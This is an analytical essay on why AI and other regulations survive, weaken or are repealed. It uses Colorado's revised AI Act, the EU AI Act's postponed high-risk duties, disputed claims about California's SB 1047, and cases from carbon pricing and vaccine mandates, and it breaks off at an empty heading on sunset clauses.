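Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed Colorado's AI bill on May 17, 2024, "with reservations." Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* quotes him warning of a "complex compliance regime" and asking legislators to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had asked him to veto the bill, arguing that legislators had rushed it. But Workday, which sells human resources software, congratulated Polis on signing it.

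Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's bill, had worked on matching bills with a Connecticut senator, but Connecticut's governor threatened a veto just before Colorado's final votes. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reported that the Polis administration wanted Rodriguez to settle for a task force. The attorney general's office, by contrast, worried that the bill contained too few safeguards.

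About a month after the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser published a letter promising to revise the law. They said they were open to delaying it and wanted it to rely less on disclosure in advance and more on investigation after the fact. Companies deciding whether to spend money on compliance now knew that the governor, the bill's sponsor and the official responsible for enforcing it all planned to change it.

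### From delay to replacement

Consumer, labor and civil rights groups asked legislators to keep and strengthen the law, in a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024). An attempt to amend or delay it failed in the spring of 2025. Governor Polis then added AI to an August special session that was mainly about a state budget shortfall. In his order, quoted by Denver7, he cited high costs for "the state, local governments, and covered businesses." The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora also asked for a pause because they feared that companies and jobs would go elsewhere, according to Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025).

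Senator Rodriguez suspected that some of those asking for changes wanted "to kill my policy" (Axios, *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session*, 2025). Legislators introduced competing bills, including one to repeal the law. Rodriguez offered a rewrite based on transparency. At its first hearing, 26 witnesses supported the rewrite, 14 wanted to amend it and three opposed it (Colorado General Assembly, *Bill Summary For SB25B-004*, 2025). The supporters included unions, disability groups and AARP. Those seeking amendments included technology companies, the Chamber of Commerce, school administrators and the governor's technology office.

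The number of witnesses is a weak measure of influence, however. More than 100 companies and organizations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to work on the Rodriguez bill, according to an Axios Denver analysis of state lobbying records cited in Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. A deal seemed close on a Sunday night but had collapsed by Monday morning, largely over who would be liable for discrimination. Legislators cut the bill down to a single change, moving the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Representative Brianna Titone withdrew as a sponsor and told colleagues that big technology companies "do not want any liability," The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. Twelve of the 14 House members who voted against the delay were Democrats who thought their party was giving in.

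In October, Polis convened a working group that met in private, where business and technology representatives often disagreed with civil rights and labor groups. By March 2026 the group had agreed unanimously on a new framework, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). Rodriguez introduced the resulting bill, SB 26-189, on May 1. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

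### What changed between the two laws

The new law repeals the old provisions and replaces them with new ones. The table compares the 2024 summary with the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
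| Risk management program | Deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessments and annual reviews | Deployers | Dropped |
| Public statement about systems and risks | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Information from developer to deployer | Required, including material for impact assessments | Kept: uses, training data, known limits and instructions |
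| Telling people that AI will influence a decision | Required | Kept, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Information after an unfavorable decision | Required | Kept: a plain description within 30 days |
| Correcting wrong personal data | Required | Kept |
| Human review of an unfavorable decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI system | Required | Dropped as a general duty |
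| Chance to fix a violation | A defense for companies that follow a recognized risk framework and correct violations | Usually 60 days' notice before a lawsuit, until 2030 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Start date | February 1, then June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The revised law drops almost all the requirements that would have made companies look for discrimination before it hurt someone. It keeps most of what an affected person could use afterward and makes some of it more precise. For example, the human reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, and must not simply accept the system's output. The law also divides fault for discrimination between developers and deployers, and voids many contract terms that would shift one party's liability to the other.

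Westword's *“Massive Amounts of Money” Doomed Colorado’s Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026) quotes Senator Rodriguez calling the new bill "whittled down to no testing, no requirements." That was an exaggeration, since companies will still have to give notices and keep records for three years, but it is a fair description of what happened to the law's preventive measures.

The budget for enforcement is tiny. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for 2026–27, enough for 0.4 of a full-time lawyer to write the rules. Its analysts expected no additional spending the following year because the department could handle complaints with its existing staff.

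In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law. The Trump administration had not itself sued a state over AI, but its Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, and a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce the old law, or any law amending it, until the state had finished its rules and the court had ruled. The new duties could therefore take effect in January 2027 without anyone able to enforce them.

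### Who got what they wanted in Colorado

Nothing suggests that ordinary Coloradans turned against the law. Few could have felt its effects, and national polls showed broad support for AI rules, though those polls don't show what Coloradans thought of this law. Its critics mostly cited costs and investment, and did not claim that voters wanted it gone.

Industry pressure explains more. Rodriguez blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent on AI policy. Business also did well on other issues that year. The state Chamber of Commerce said it had defeated 13 of the 15 bills it opposed (Axios, 2026). But the governor had doubts from the first day, and state agencies and the largest cities also complained about the cost. These officials gave the industry's objections more weight than lobbyists could have alone.

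The federal government's role is harder to judge. Rodriguez said the new bill responded to Washington's different direction on AI, and Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) noted that it left out a diversity provision the Justice Department had challenged. But the working group had published a nearly identical draft in March, before xAI sued, so the lawsuit can't have produced the compromise, though it may have hurried legislators along.

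Missing guidance also mattered. Two months before the law was due to apply, the state had not finished the rules for carrying it out.

People who see the outcome as a retreat can point to the duties in the table that disappeared. The May 2026 hearing also supports their view. Consumer Reports, a communications workers' union and the legal group Towards Justice had supported Rodriguez's 2025 rewrite, but each wanted to amend the 2026 version, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). The Chamber of Commerce also sought amendments. The working group had wanted to give companies up to 90 days to fix violations, but Rodriguez had cut this to 60 and added the 2030 expiry date.

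The new law can be called a repair because the old one had never protected anyone and the new one is much more likely to survive. No witness at that hearing opposed it outright. The ACLU and the Colorado Technology Association both supported it, and several Republicans sponsored it, whereas most House Republicans had voted against the 2024 law. A union-backed coalition called it "a good first step" in The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). The coalition's spokesperson welcomed the path to holding developers accountable when their technology discriminates.

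Both descriptions are partly right, but "retreat" better describes the change in the law's purpose, which went from preventing discrimination to telling people about a decision and letting them challenge it. The new law won broad support partly because it had this lower goal. It will also lose its most persistent defender as it takes effect because, as IAPP pointed out, term limits force Rodriguez out of the legislature after 2026.

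### The European Union's timetable

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but Article 113 spread the start dates of its duties over three years. An amendment in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, moved the dates for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, lists the new dates.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
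|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and elevators | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | Not in the original Act | December 2, 2026 |

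The high-risk duties resemble those in Colorado's 2024 law but go further. A provider has to manage risks throughout a system's life, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must also show that the system meets these requirements before selling it. Unlike Colorado, the EU kept the main duties, but the amendment postponed them by 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 months for products.

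The duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, stayed in force. Their developers must document how a model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to fine developers of both kinds of model in August 2026.

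This difference within one statute is evidence about phase-in periods. When the Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, the duties for general-purpose models had applied for three months. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral had signed a code of practice that explained how to meet them, though Meta had refused. The high-risk duties had not started, and companies lacked the standards they needed to comply.

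But the two sets of duties also affect different companies. General-purpose models come from a few developers, most of them American, while the high-risk duties would fall on manufacturers, banks and employers across Europe, which have more influence with their own governments. Taking effect early also did not fully protect a duty, since the Commission proposed to relieve companies of the duty to make sure their staff understood AI, which had applied since February 2025.

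### What drove the European delay

Missing standards were a real problem because the Act lets a company presume it complies if it follows official European technical standards. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, but the standards were late. The Commission then missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. A manufacturer facing the August 2026 date would have had to design its products without knowing what inspectors would accept.

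In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year delay. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause, but proposed a delay four months later. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, calculated from the EU's lobbying register in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million in 2023. That total covers lobbying on every digital law, so it doesn't show how much was spent seeking this delay.

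Fear of falling behind made politicians receptive. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that Europe was losing ground in technology, partly because of regulation. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. President Trump had also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

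Public opinion again seems to have had little to do with the delay. In a Eurobarometer survey that the Commission published in February 2025, 84% of Europeans said that AI in the workplace needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. The EU then postponed its rules for hiring software, among other systems. More than 120 civil society groups objected to the wider package, but it is hard to build a public campaign around a change of date in a technical law.

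The changes are easier to see as a repair in Europe than in Colorado, because a duty that applies in December 2027 with usable standards could do more good than one that applied in August 2026 without them. Whether Europe's delay was instead a retreat depends on what happens next. If the standards are late again, companies that waited will be able to cite this delay as a precedent for another, and those that prepared for 2026 will have learned that preparing early wasn't worth it.

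### The nudification ban

The same amendment also made the AI Act stricter by banning apps that use AI to turn photographs of real people into fake nude images without their consent. The ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material as well. The Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban had taken effect in December.

The Commission's original proposal contained no such ban. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualized pictures, which caused outrage in many countries. European lawmakers were already working on the amendment, so they could include a response in it.

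In this case public opinion turned against AI, and the resulting rule had a phase-in of only about four months. The victims were easy to identify, and few respectable companies wanted to defend the product. People rejected by hiring software may never find out why, so no comparable group of victims spoke up for the high-risk duties. Public anger can therefore get a ban added to an AI law without protecting the duties already in it.

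### How long a phase-in should be

Colorado originally allowed more than 20 months between signing and application, and the EU allowed two to three years for its high-risk duties. Both periods gave opponents time to organize and AI time to change. Shorter periods would have limited both, but they can cause other problems. A bank can't document years of old training data in a few weeks, and small companies often depend on suppliers who are waiting for the same guidance. The American seat-belt interlock is an example of what can happen when regulators impose a design they haven't tested properly. California's frontier AI law took effect about three months after the governor signed it, but it covers only a handful of developers, several of which already published similar safety plans.

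Legislators could instead start the simpler duties early. Colorado could have required notices and human review in 2025 and left impact assessments until later. By the special session, some people would have used an appeal to get a loan or a job interview, and employers would have known what the notices cost. This might not have saved the assessments, since the governor and the industry objected to them from the beginning, but legislators would have had evidence as well as forecasts.

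Officials could also finish the guidance before the compliance period begins. The Commission originally proposed something similar for the high-risk duties, which would have applied six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates. A flexible date means companies don't have to comply without guidance, but it also gives them an incentive to delay the standards, and their employees sit on the committees that write them. With a fixed date, companies know when to be ready, provided they believe legislators won't move it again.

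## What false claims do to support for a rule

Employers and manufacturers fought the Colorado and EU laws largely with forecasts of what compliance would cost, which nobody can check until the laws' duties apply. But anyone can check an objection about what a law contains by reading its text. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, falsely claimed that it could send programmers to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software. Two weeks before the governor vetoed the bill, most Californians who were asked a reasonably balanced question still supported it, so the veto doesn't show that the claim turned the public against it.

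### Four steps from a claim to a repeal

A false claim can overturn a rule through public opinion only if people hear it and believe it, the belief lowers their support for the rule, and lawmakers act on that change. In a hypothetical example, 40% of voters hear a claim, 30% of those believe it, and support for the rule among believers falls by 20 percentage points. Overall support then falls by 0.4 × 0.3 × 20, or 2.4 points. That could defeat a ballot measure polling at 51%, but it would make little difference to a rule with 70% support.

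Lobbyists can also bypass voters by making false claims directly to legislators or by misleading officials about public opinion, as broadband companies did when they funded millions of fake comments against net neutrality.

### Carbon rebates that people didn't notice

Carbon pricing provides the best measurements, because some governments return the revenue to households and researchers can compare what people think they received with what they actually received. In April 2019, Canada's federal government began charging for carbon in fuel in provinces without an equivalent scheme. It returned the money through a credit on income tax returns, and about 80% of households got back more than they paid.

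Political scientists surveyed the same Canadians up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020. Just after the first rebates arrived, only 55% of respondents in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan knew they had received one. The average guess at the amount was C$149 in Ontario, where the true average was C$217, and C$268 in Saskatchewan, where it was C$444.

The researchers then showed half of 605 participants a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate. These people raised their estimates of the rebate, but their support for carbon pricing didn't change. They also became more likely to think the policy cost them money overall, and this shift was concentrated among Conservative voters. This may be because the form showed the rebate but not what the household had paid, so people compared a modest sum with their own guess at the cost.

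A similar experiment in Switzerland had a better result. The Swiss receive their carbon rebate as a discount on health insurance, and after more than ten years 85% of them didn't know it. When the researchers asked people to find their insurance forms and then showed them the discount, support for the existing tax rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but support for a higher tax did not rise. Most of these people had probably never heard a false claim about the rebate, which the government had put where few people would notice it.

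In France, few people supported a proposed carbon tax, and many held overly pessimistic beliefs about its effects. Douenne and Fabre recall in a column on their research that the government dropped its planned carbon tax increases after the "yellow vest" protests that began in 2018. For *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022), they asked a representative sample about a carbon tax with the revenue returned equally to every adult. Douenne reports that 70% of households would have gained financially, but only 10% of respondents supported the policy. Most expected to lose money. They also wrongly thought the policy would hit poorer people hardest, and they doubted that it would help the environment.

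*Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (Douenne and Fabre, 2020), an earlier version of the study, estimated that correcting all three beliefs would be enough to produce majority approval of the tax. But new information convinced only a small minority, and people accepted bad news about the tax more readily than good news. Pessimistic beliefs led people to reject the tax, which in turn made them more pessimistic. A government that waits for a backlash before explaining its policy will therefore be addressing people who are already inclined to disbelieve it.

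### How Canada's consumer charge ended

Canada's carbon charge rose from C$20 a tonne in 2019 to C$80 in April 2024, while high inflation was raising other prices too. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, promised to "axe the tax" and blamed it for the cost of living. The Bank of Canada had estimated that the annual increases added only about 0.15 percentage points to inflation.

It was less clear who gained. Canada's fiscal watchdog, the Parliamentary Budget Officer, found that most households gained when it counted only the charge and the rebate. When it also counted estimated losses in wages and investment income, the average household in most of the affected provinces lost money. Politicians on each side could therefore quote an official figure and accuse the other of lying. In 2024 the office admitted that the second estimate had wrongly included the separate carbon price on industry.

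In March 2025, on the day he took office, the Liberal prime minister Mark Carney set the consumer charge to zero from April 1. The Liberals, who had created the charge, won the election in April and kept the carbon price for industry, which voters didn't see at the gas pump.

False beliefs about the rebate can't explain the timing. Canadians already underestimated the rebate in 2019, when the Liberals won an election with the charge in place, and support for carbon pricing stayed fairly stable over the following months. Support also split sharply by party. In Ontario in May 2020, 75% of Liberal supporters favored carbon pricing, compared with 32% of Conservatives. The carbon price, inflation and the strength of the Conservative campaign all changed later. The misunderstanding made the charge easier to attack because few people would miss a rebate they had not noticed.

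### Vaccination and party identity

Every American state requires children to have certain vaccines before they start school, and most allow parents to refuse for religious or personal reasons. The best-known false claim about these vaccines is that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism. It dates from a 1998 paper that the *Lancet* retracted in 2010. The claim spread around the world, but the mandates stayed in place for two decades, and several states made theirs stricter. California ended personal and religious exemptions in 2015 after a measles outbreak at Disneyland. New York and Maine did the same in 2019, and Connecticut ended its religious exemption in 2021. When opponents forced a referendum in Maine in March 2020, about 73% of voters kept the stricter law.

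Then the pandemic made vaccination a partisan issue. Pew Research Center found that the share of Republicans who supported requiring the MMR vaccine for public school fell from 79% in 2019 to 57% in 2023, while the share of Democrats went from 86% to 85%. The science on measles had not changed in those four years. Republicans had been through a fight over COVID-19 vaccines and mandates, and many seem to have carried their distrust over to older vaccines. False claims were part of that fight, but so was anger at real restrictions, and the polls don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

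Misleading stories may have done more damage than outright falsehoods. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand examined vaccine-related links on Facebook in early 2021, combining data on what users saw with experiments on how headlines affected people's willingness to be vaccinated. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false drew only 0.3% of the views. The researchers estimated that unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines reduced vaccination 46 times as much as the flagged links did. One of the most viewed was a newspaper report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a shot, which was accurate but could lead readers to a false conclusion.

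Most of the school mandates have survived but lost some of their effect. About 95.2% of kindergartners had the required MMR doses in the 2019–20 school year, just above the 95% usually needed to prevent measles outbreaks. By 2024–25, coverage had fallen to 92.5%. Over the same period, the share of kindergartners with an exemption from at least one vaccine rose from about 2.5% to 3.6%. Most state laws already let parents opt out, so they could do so without repealing the mandates.

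Attacks on the mandates themselves have become more serious since 2023, when a federal judge ordered Mississippi to allow religious exemptions. In 2025 Idaho passed a law that bars businesses, governments and schools from requiring most medical interventions. That September, Florida's surgeon general announced a plan to end all the state's vaccine mandates. His department could drop four vaccines by changing a rule, but the measles and polio requirements are in a statute, so removing them takes a vote of the legislature.

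West Virginia's Republican-controlled House of Delegates voted down a bill for religious exemptions in March 2025, even though the state's Republican governor had ordered officials to grant them. The federal government recommended vaccinating every child against 17 diseases until January 2026, when it cut the number to 11. Medical groups challenged the change in court. The change did not directly repeal any mandate, because states set their own school requirements.

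This history should worry supporters of AI rules, who often point to agreement between the parties. In Millman's 2026 figures, 68% of Republicans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Pew asked a different question, about school vaccination, but Republican support there was above 68% in 2019 and fell by 22 points in four years.

### What critics and supporters claimed about SB 1047

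State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write a safety protocol, test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut a model down. The state senate passed an amended version 32 to 1 in May. Legislators rewrote the bill several more times over the summer, so whether a claim about it was accurate depends partly on when somebody made it.

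The table uses the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) for the June 5 text and an official analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), for the amendments later that month. It also uses the Legislature's final version of the bill.

| Disputed claim | June 5 | Late June | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail | An executive certifies compliance under penalty of perjury | Same | Signed statement, no perjury clause |
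| Open models would be impossible | Shutdown covers copies held by the developer or a computing cluster | Shutdown covers "a covered model" and derivatives the developer controls | Shutdown covers only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Startups would have to comply | Applies to models that cost over $100 million to train | Also applies to large-scale fine-tuning, with no dollar threshold | Fine-tuning counts only if it costs over $10 million |

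The claim about jail was the least defensible. Y Combinator, which funds startups, wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse." Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about a model would not count. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued more carefully that executives would have to swear to estimates of how much harm a model might do, and that fear of prosecution could affect what they built or disclosed. That is a reasonable worry about a badly designed form, but it does not support the claim that developers could be jailed just for failing to predict misuse.

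The critics' claims about open models, which anyone can download and modify, were better founded. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that the AI Alliance, a coalition including Meta and IBM, said the bill would penalize companies for opening their models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that a shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, since a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* rejected the claim that the bill would ban open models, because the requirement covered only copies still in the company's possession. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), though generally critical of the opponents, calls this point "more ambiguous." After the June amendments, one line in the definition of a shutdown referred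 to any covered model, without saying who had to control it. Legislators fixed the wording in August. Even then, a developer that released a dangerous model without restrictions could have faced a lawsuit for failing to take reasonable care.

The claim about startups was mostly wrong. Andreessen Horowitz said that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but the bill defined a developer as someone who trained such a model or fine-tuned one with a very large amount of computing power. The firm was right that the late June text set no dollar threshold for fine-tuning. Its evidence that young companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training was weaker, because the firm mainly cited startups that had raised that much from investors.

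Supporters exaggerated too. Wiener told the investors in his letter that the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. According to Brookings, the attorney general could at that time also have sued over negligent safety practices before any harm. Wiener also wrote that the June amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown rule did not cover models outside a developer's possession, but those amendments had introduced the ambiguous line. He answered the claim that companies would leave the state by saying that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the text contained no such condition.

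The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill did not create a licensing regime. But the committee's own amendments would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The government would not have issued the certificate itself, though that difference might not have mattered to a company waiting to launch a product. The final bill replaced this requirement with an annual audit.

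Some false claims had been true of an earlier draft. In an August letter criticizing the bill, several House Democrats from California claimed that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply on the website of the bill's supporters, disputes this claim. The June 5 version had required developers to implement such guidance, but by August the bill required them only to consider it. When a legislature keeps improving a bill, some critics can therefore honestly object to requirements it has since dropped, while others make the same objections knowing they are out of date.

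### What the claims did to the bill

The claims seem to have changed the bill's text more than they changed public opinion. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that the August amendments replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones and removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new regulator. Critics had also said that developers would have to prove their models could never cause a catastrophe, but the bill required "reasonable assurance," which it defined as short of certainty. Brookings thinks this misreading probably helped persuade legislators to adopt a "reasonable care" standard instead, which is more familiar to courts but likely to be less demanding.

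The most important concession was made at Anthropic's request and was unrelated to any false claim. Legislators removed most of the attorney general's power to sue before harm had occurred or was imminent, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator stayed opposed even after legislators removed the perjury clause. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* acknowledged the improvement but still described the earlier version as "arresting researchers for publishing open source models." Removing a provision that critics have misrepresented doesn't necessarily win them over, because it may not have been their main objection.

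The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, citing concerns about which models it covered (Foley, 2024). He argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it targeted. That is almost the opposite of the complaint that the bill would burden startups, and his message did not rely on the claim about jail either. His stated reasons may not be his real ones. Fortune (2024) described opposition from prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who objected to regulating models instead of their uses and warned of losing ground to China. Newsom could have shared those concerns without believing any false claim about what the bill said.

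### How wording moved the polls

Three polls on SB 1047 produced such different results that each side could claim public support. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates stronger oversight of AI, ran its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) in July. In August the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). AIPI's September poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, used questions the institute wrote with Dean Ball, a researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI.

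| Poll | What the question told people | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Safety tests and liability for catastrophes; arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Fines for small startups and jobs leaving California | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits and a state board; arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

According to the August question, the bill would make "small startup companies" pay up to tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats." The question included no argument for the bill. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill. The bill did contain fines that large, but they applied to developers of models costing over $100 million.

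The 34-point gap in support between the August and September polls is the best available clue to how much the startup claim could have reduced support if every voter had heard it and nobody had answered it. The comparison is limited because the polls used different samples and the August poll offered a neutral answer, which 26% chose. The August question also mentioned lost jobs, so the false claim can't account for the whole gap. In September, voters read the critics' real arguments alongside the supporters' and still favored the bill by more than two to one.

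Support was weaker when the September poll told voters which politicians, companies and experts were on each side, with 48% agreeing with the supporters and 33% with the critics. Legislators weakened the bill even though only 23% of Californians in AIPI's *Poll* on Anthropic's proposals wanted it less strict, while 55% preferred to keep it as it was.

### Persuasion and correction by AI

Since then, researchers have found that AI models can change political views more than most advertising does. In an experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. The most persuasive setup moved people about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and 26 points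 if they had disagreed at first. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, because the models made more factual claims and got more of them wrong.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In a December 2025 *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Bai and colleagues (2025) found that short AI-written messages on policies such as a carbon tax shifted views by a few points, about as much as messages written by people.

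AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss their evidence for it with a model. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. This worked much better than the French carbon tax information, perhaps because the model could answer each person's own reasons. But in experiments that Costello and colleagues released in January 2026, a model was about as good at talking people into a conspiracy theory as out of one. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

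Researchers in these studies paid participants for their attention, and nobody from the other side interrupted. In a real campaign, most of the effect would be lost because few voters would have such a conversation at all. If 5% of voters had one about an AI law and a tenth of them switched sides (these numbers are also invented), support would change by half a percentage point. The effect could be much larger if people routinely asked a chatbot how to vote. The companies that run the most popular chatbots would also be subject to a frontier AI law, so they would have an interest in how the chatbots answered.

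### Are false claims just a cover?

A skeptic would say that false claims matter less than this suggests, because people oppose a rule for their interests or their party and then pick up whatever argument is going around. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that it had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, which is reason enough to oppose a law on AI developers. Correcting false claims also often doesn't change people's loyalties. Nyhan and colleagues (2020) showed Americans fact-checks of statements by Donald Trump. Trump's supporters came to hold more accurate beliefs, but they liked him just as much.

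The skeptical view fits Canada and SB 1047 fairly well. True information didn't raise Canadians' support for carbon pricing, and removing the perjury clause didn't win over the investors. The view fits France and Switzerland less well. Beliefs about the carbon tax independently affected French support, even if they were hard to change, and learning about the rebate made the Swiss somewhat more favorable. It fits vaccination worst, because Republicans had no strong party position on measles vaccines in 2019. The loyalty that now makes false claims about vaccines persuasive had not yet formed, and such claims probably helped create it.

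Interests and loyalties therefore seem to determine who attacks a rule, while false claims affect who joins in and what legislators concede to calm opponents. Many of the claims grew out of something real, such as a rising fuel price or a perjury clause, so flatly denying them rarely settled the matter. A backlash against real losses is harder to answer because correcting false claims doesn't remove the losses.

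Careful drafting can remove some of the provisions that false claims distort. The frontier AI law that Wiener wrote in 2025 had no perjury clause or shutdown requirement, and it reserved its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This made it hard to convince startup founders that the law would put them in jail. Newsom signed it, but it also lacked SB 1047's audits and liability, so the industry had much less to oppose.

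## How legal form and party control affect survival

A rule's legal form determines how many people have to agree before it ends, and party control affects whether they want to end it. President Trump needed only a signature to revoke President Biden's AI order, but California's legislators would have to pass another law to repeal the frontier AI law that Governor Newsom signed in 2025.

### What it takes to undo each kind of rule

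The table ranks seven legal forms in the United States, starting with the easiest to undo.

| Legal form | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|
| Company pledge | A decision by the company |
| Executive order | The president's signature |
| Agency rule | A new rulemaking that holds up in court, or a quick vote of Congress |
| Treaty | In practice, notice from the president |
| Federal statute | The House, usually 60 senators, and the president |
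| Voter initiative | In California, usually another statewide vote; in some states, an ordinary act of the legislature |
| Constitutional amendment | Two-thirds of both chambers of Congress, and 38 states |

A company can drop a pledge by editing a web page. In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles to remove a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, and nobody outside the company could block the change. A president can revoke an executive order without anyone else's approval, so the order's survival depends heavily on who wins the next election.

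Before an agency can repeal a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that a court will accept. In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the administration had not justified the decision, so Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole had to take up the question again in 1984.

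Congress can bypass this procedure under the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities cancel a recent rule if the president agrees. The agency then can't issue a similar rule without a new law. Congress canceled 16 rules this way in 2017 and 2018. Officials can also stop enforcing a rule before they formally repeal it. The Commerce Department did this in May 2025 with a Biden rule restricting exports of advanced AI chips, two days before companies had to comply.

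Treaties are less durable than the two-thirds Senate vote required to approve them might suggest. President Trump withdrew from a missile treaty with Russia in 2019 and a treaty on surveillance flights in 2020 without asking the Senate. A treaty's terms are more likely to last if Congress has also written them into a statute. If a president left the Montreal Protocol, for example, the Clean Air Act would still restrict ozone-destroying chemicals in the United States.

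A bill to repeal a federal statute can be blocked at several points, but the Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority if the bill is limited to taxes and spending. State laws have less protection because most state senates have no filibuster and, in recent years, one party has controlled both the legislature and the governorship in most states.

Ballot initiatives vary the most in durability. California's legislature needs a seven-eighths majority to amend the state's 2020 ride-hailing initiative, whereas South Dakota's legislature repealed an ethics law in February 2017, less than three months after voters approved it. The United States has repealed only one amendment to its Constitution, Prohibition, but a constitution would still be a bad place to set a computing threshold.

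### Sunset clauses

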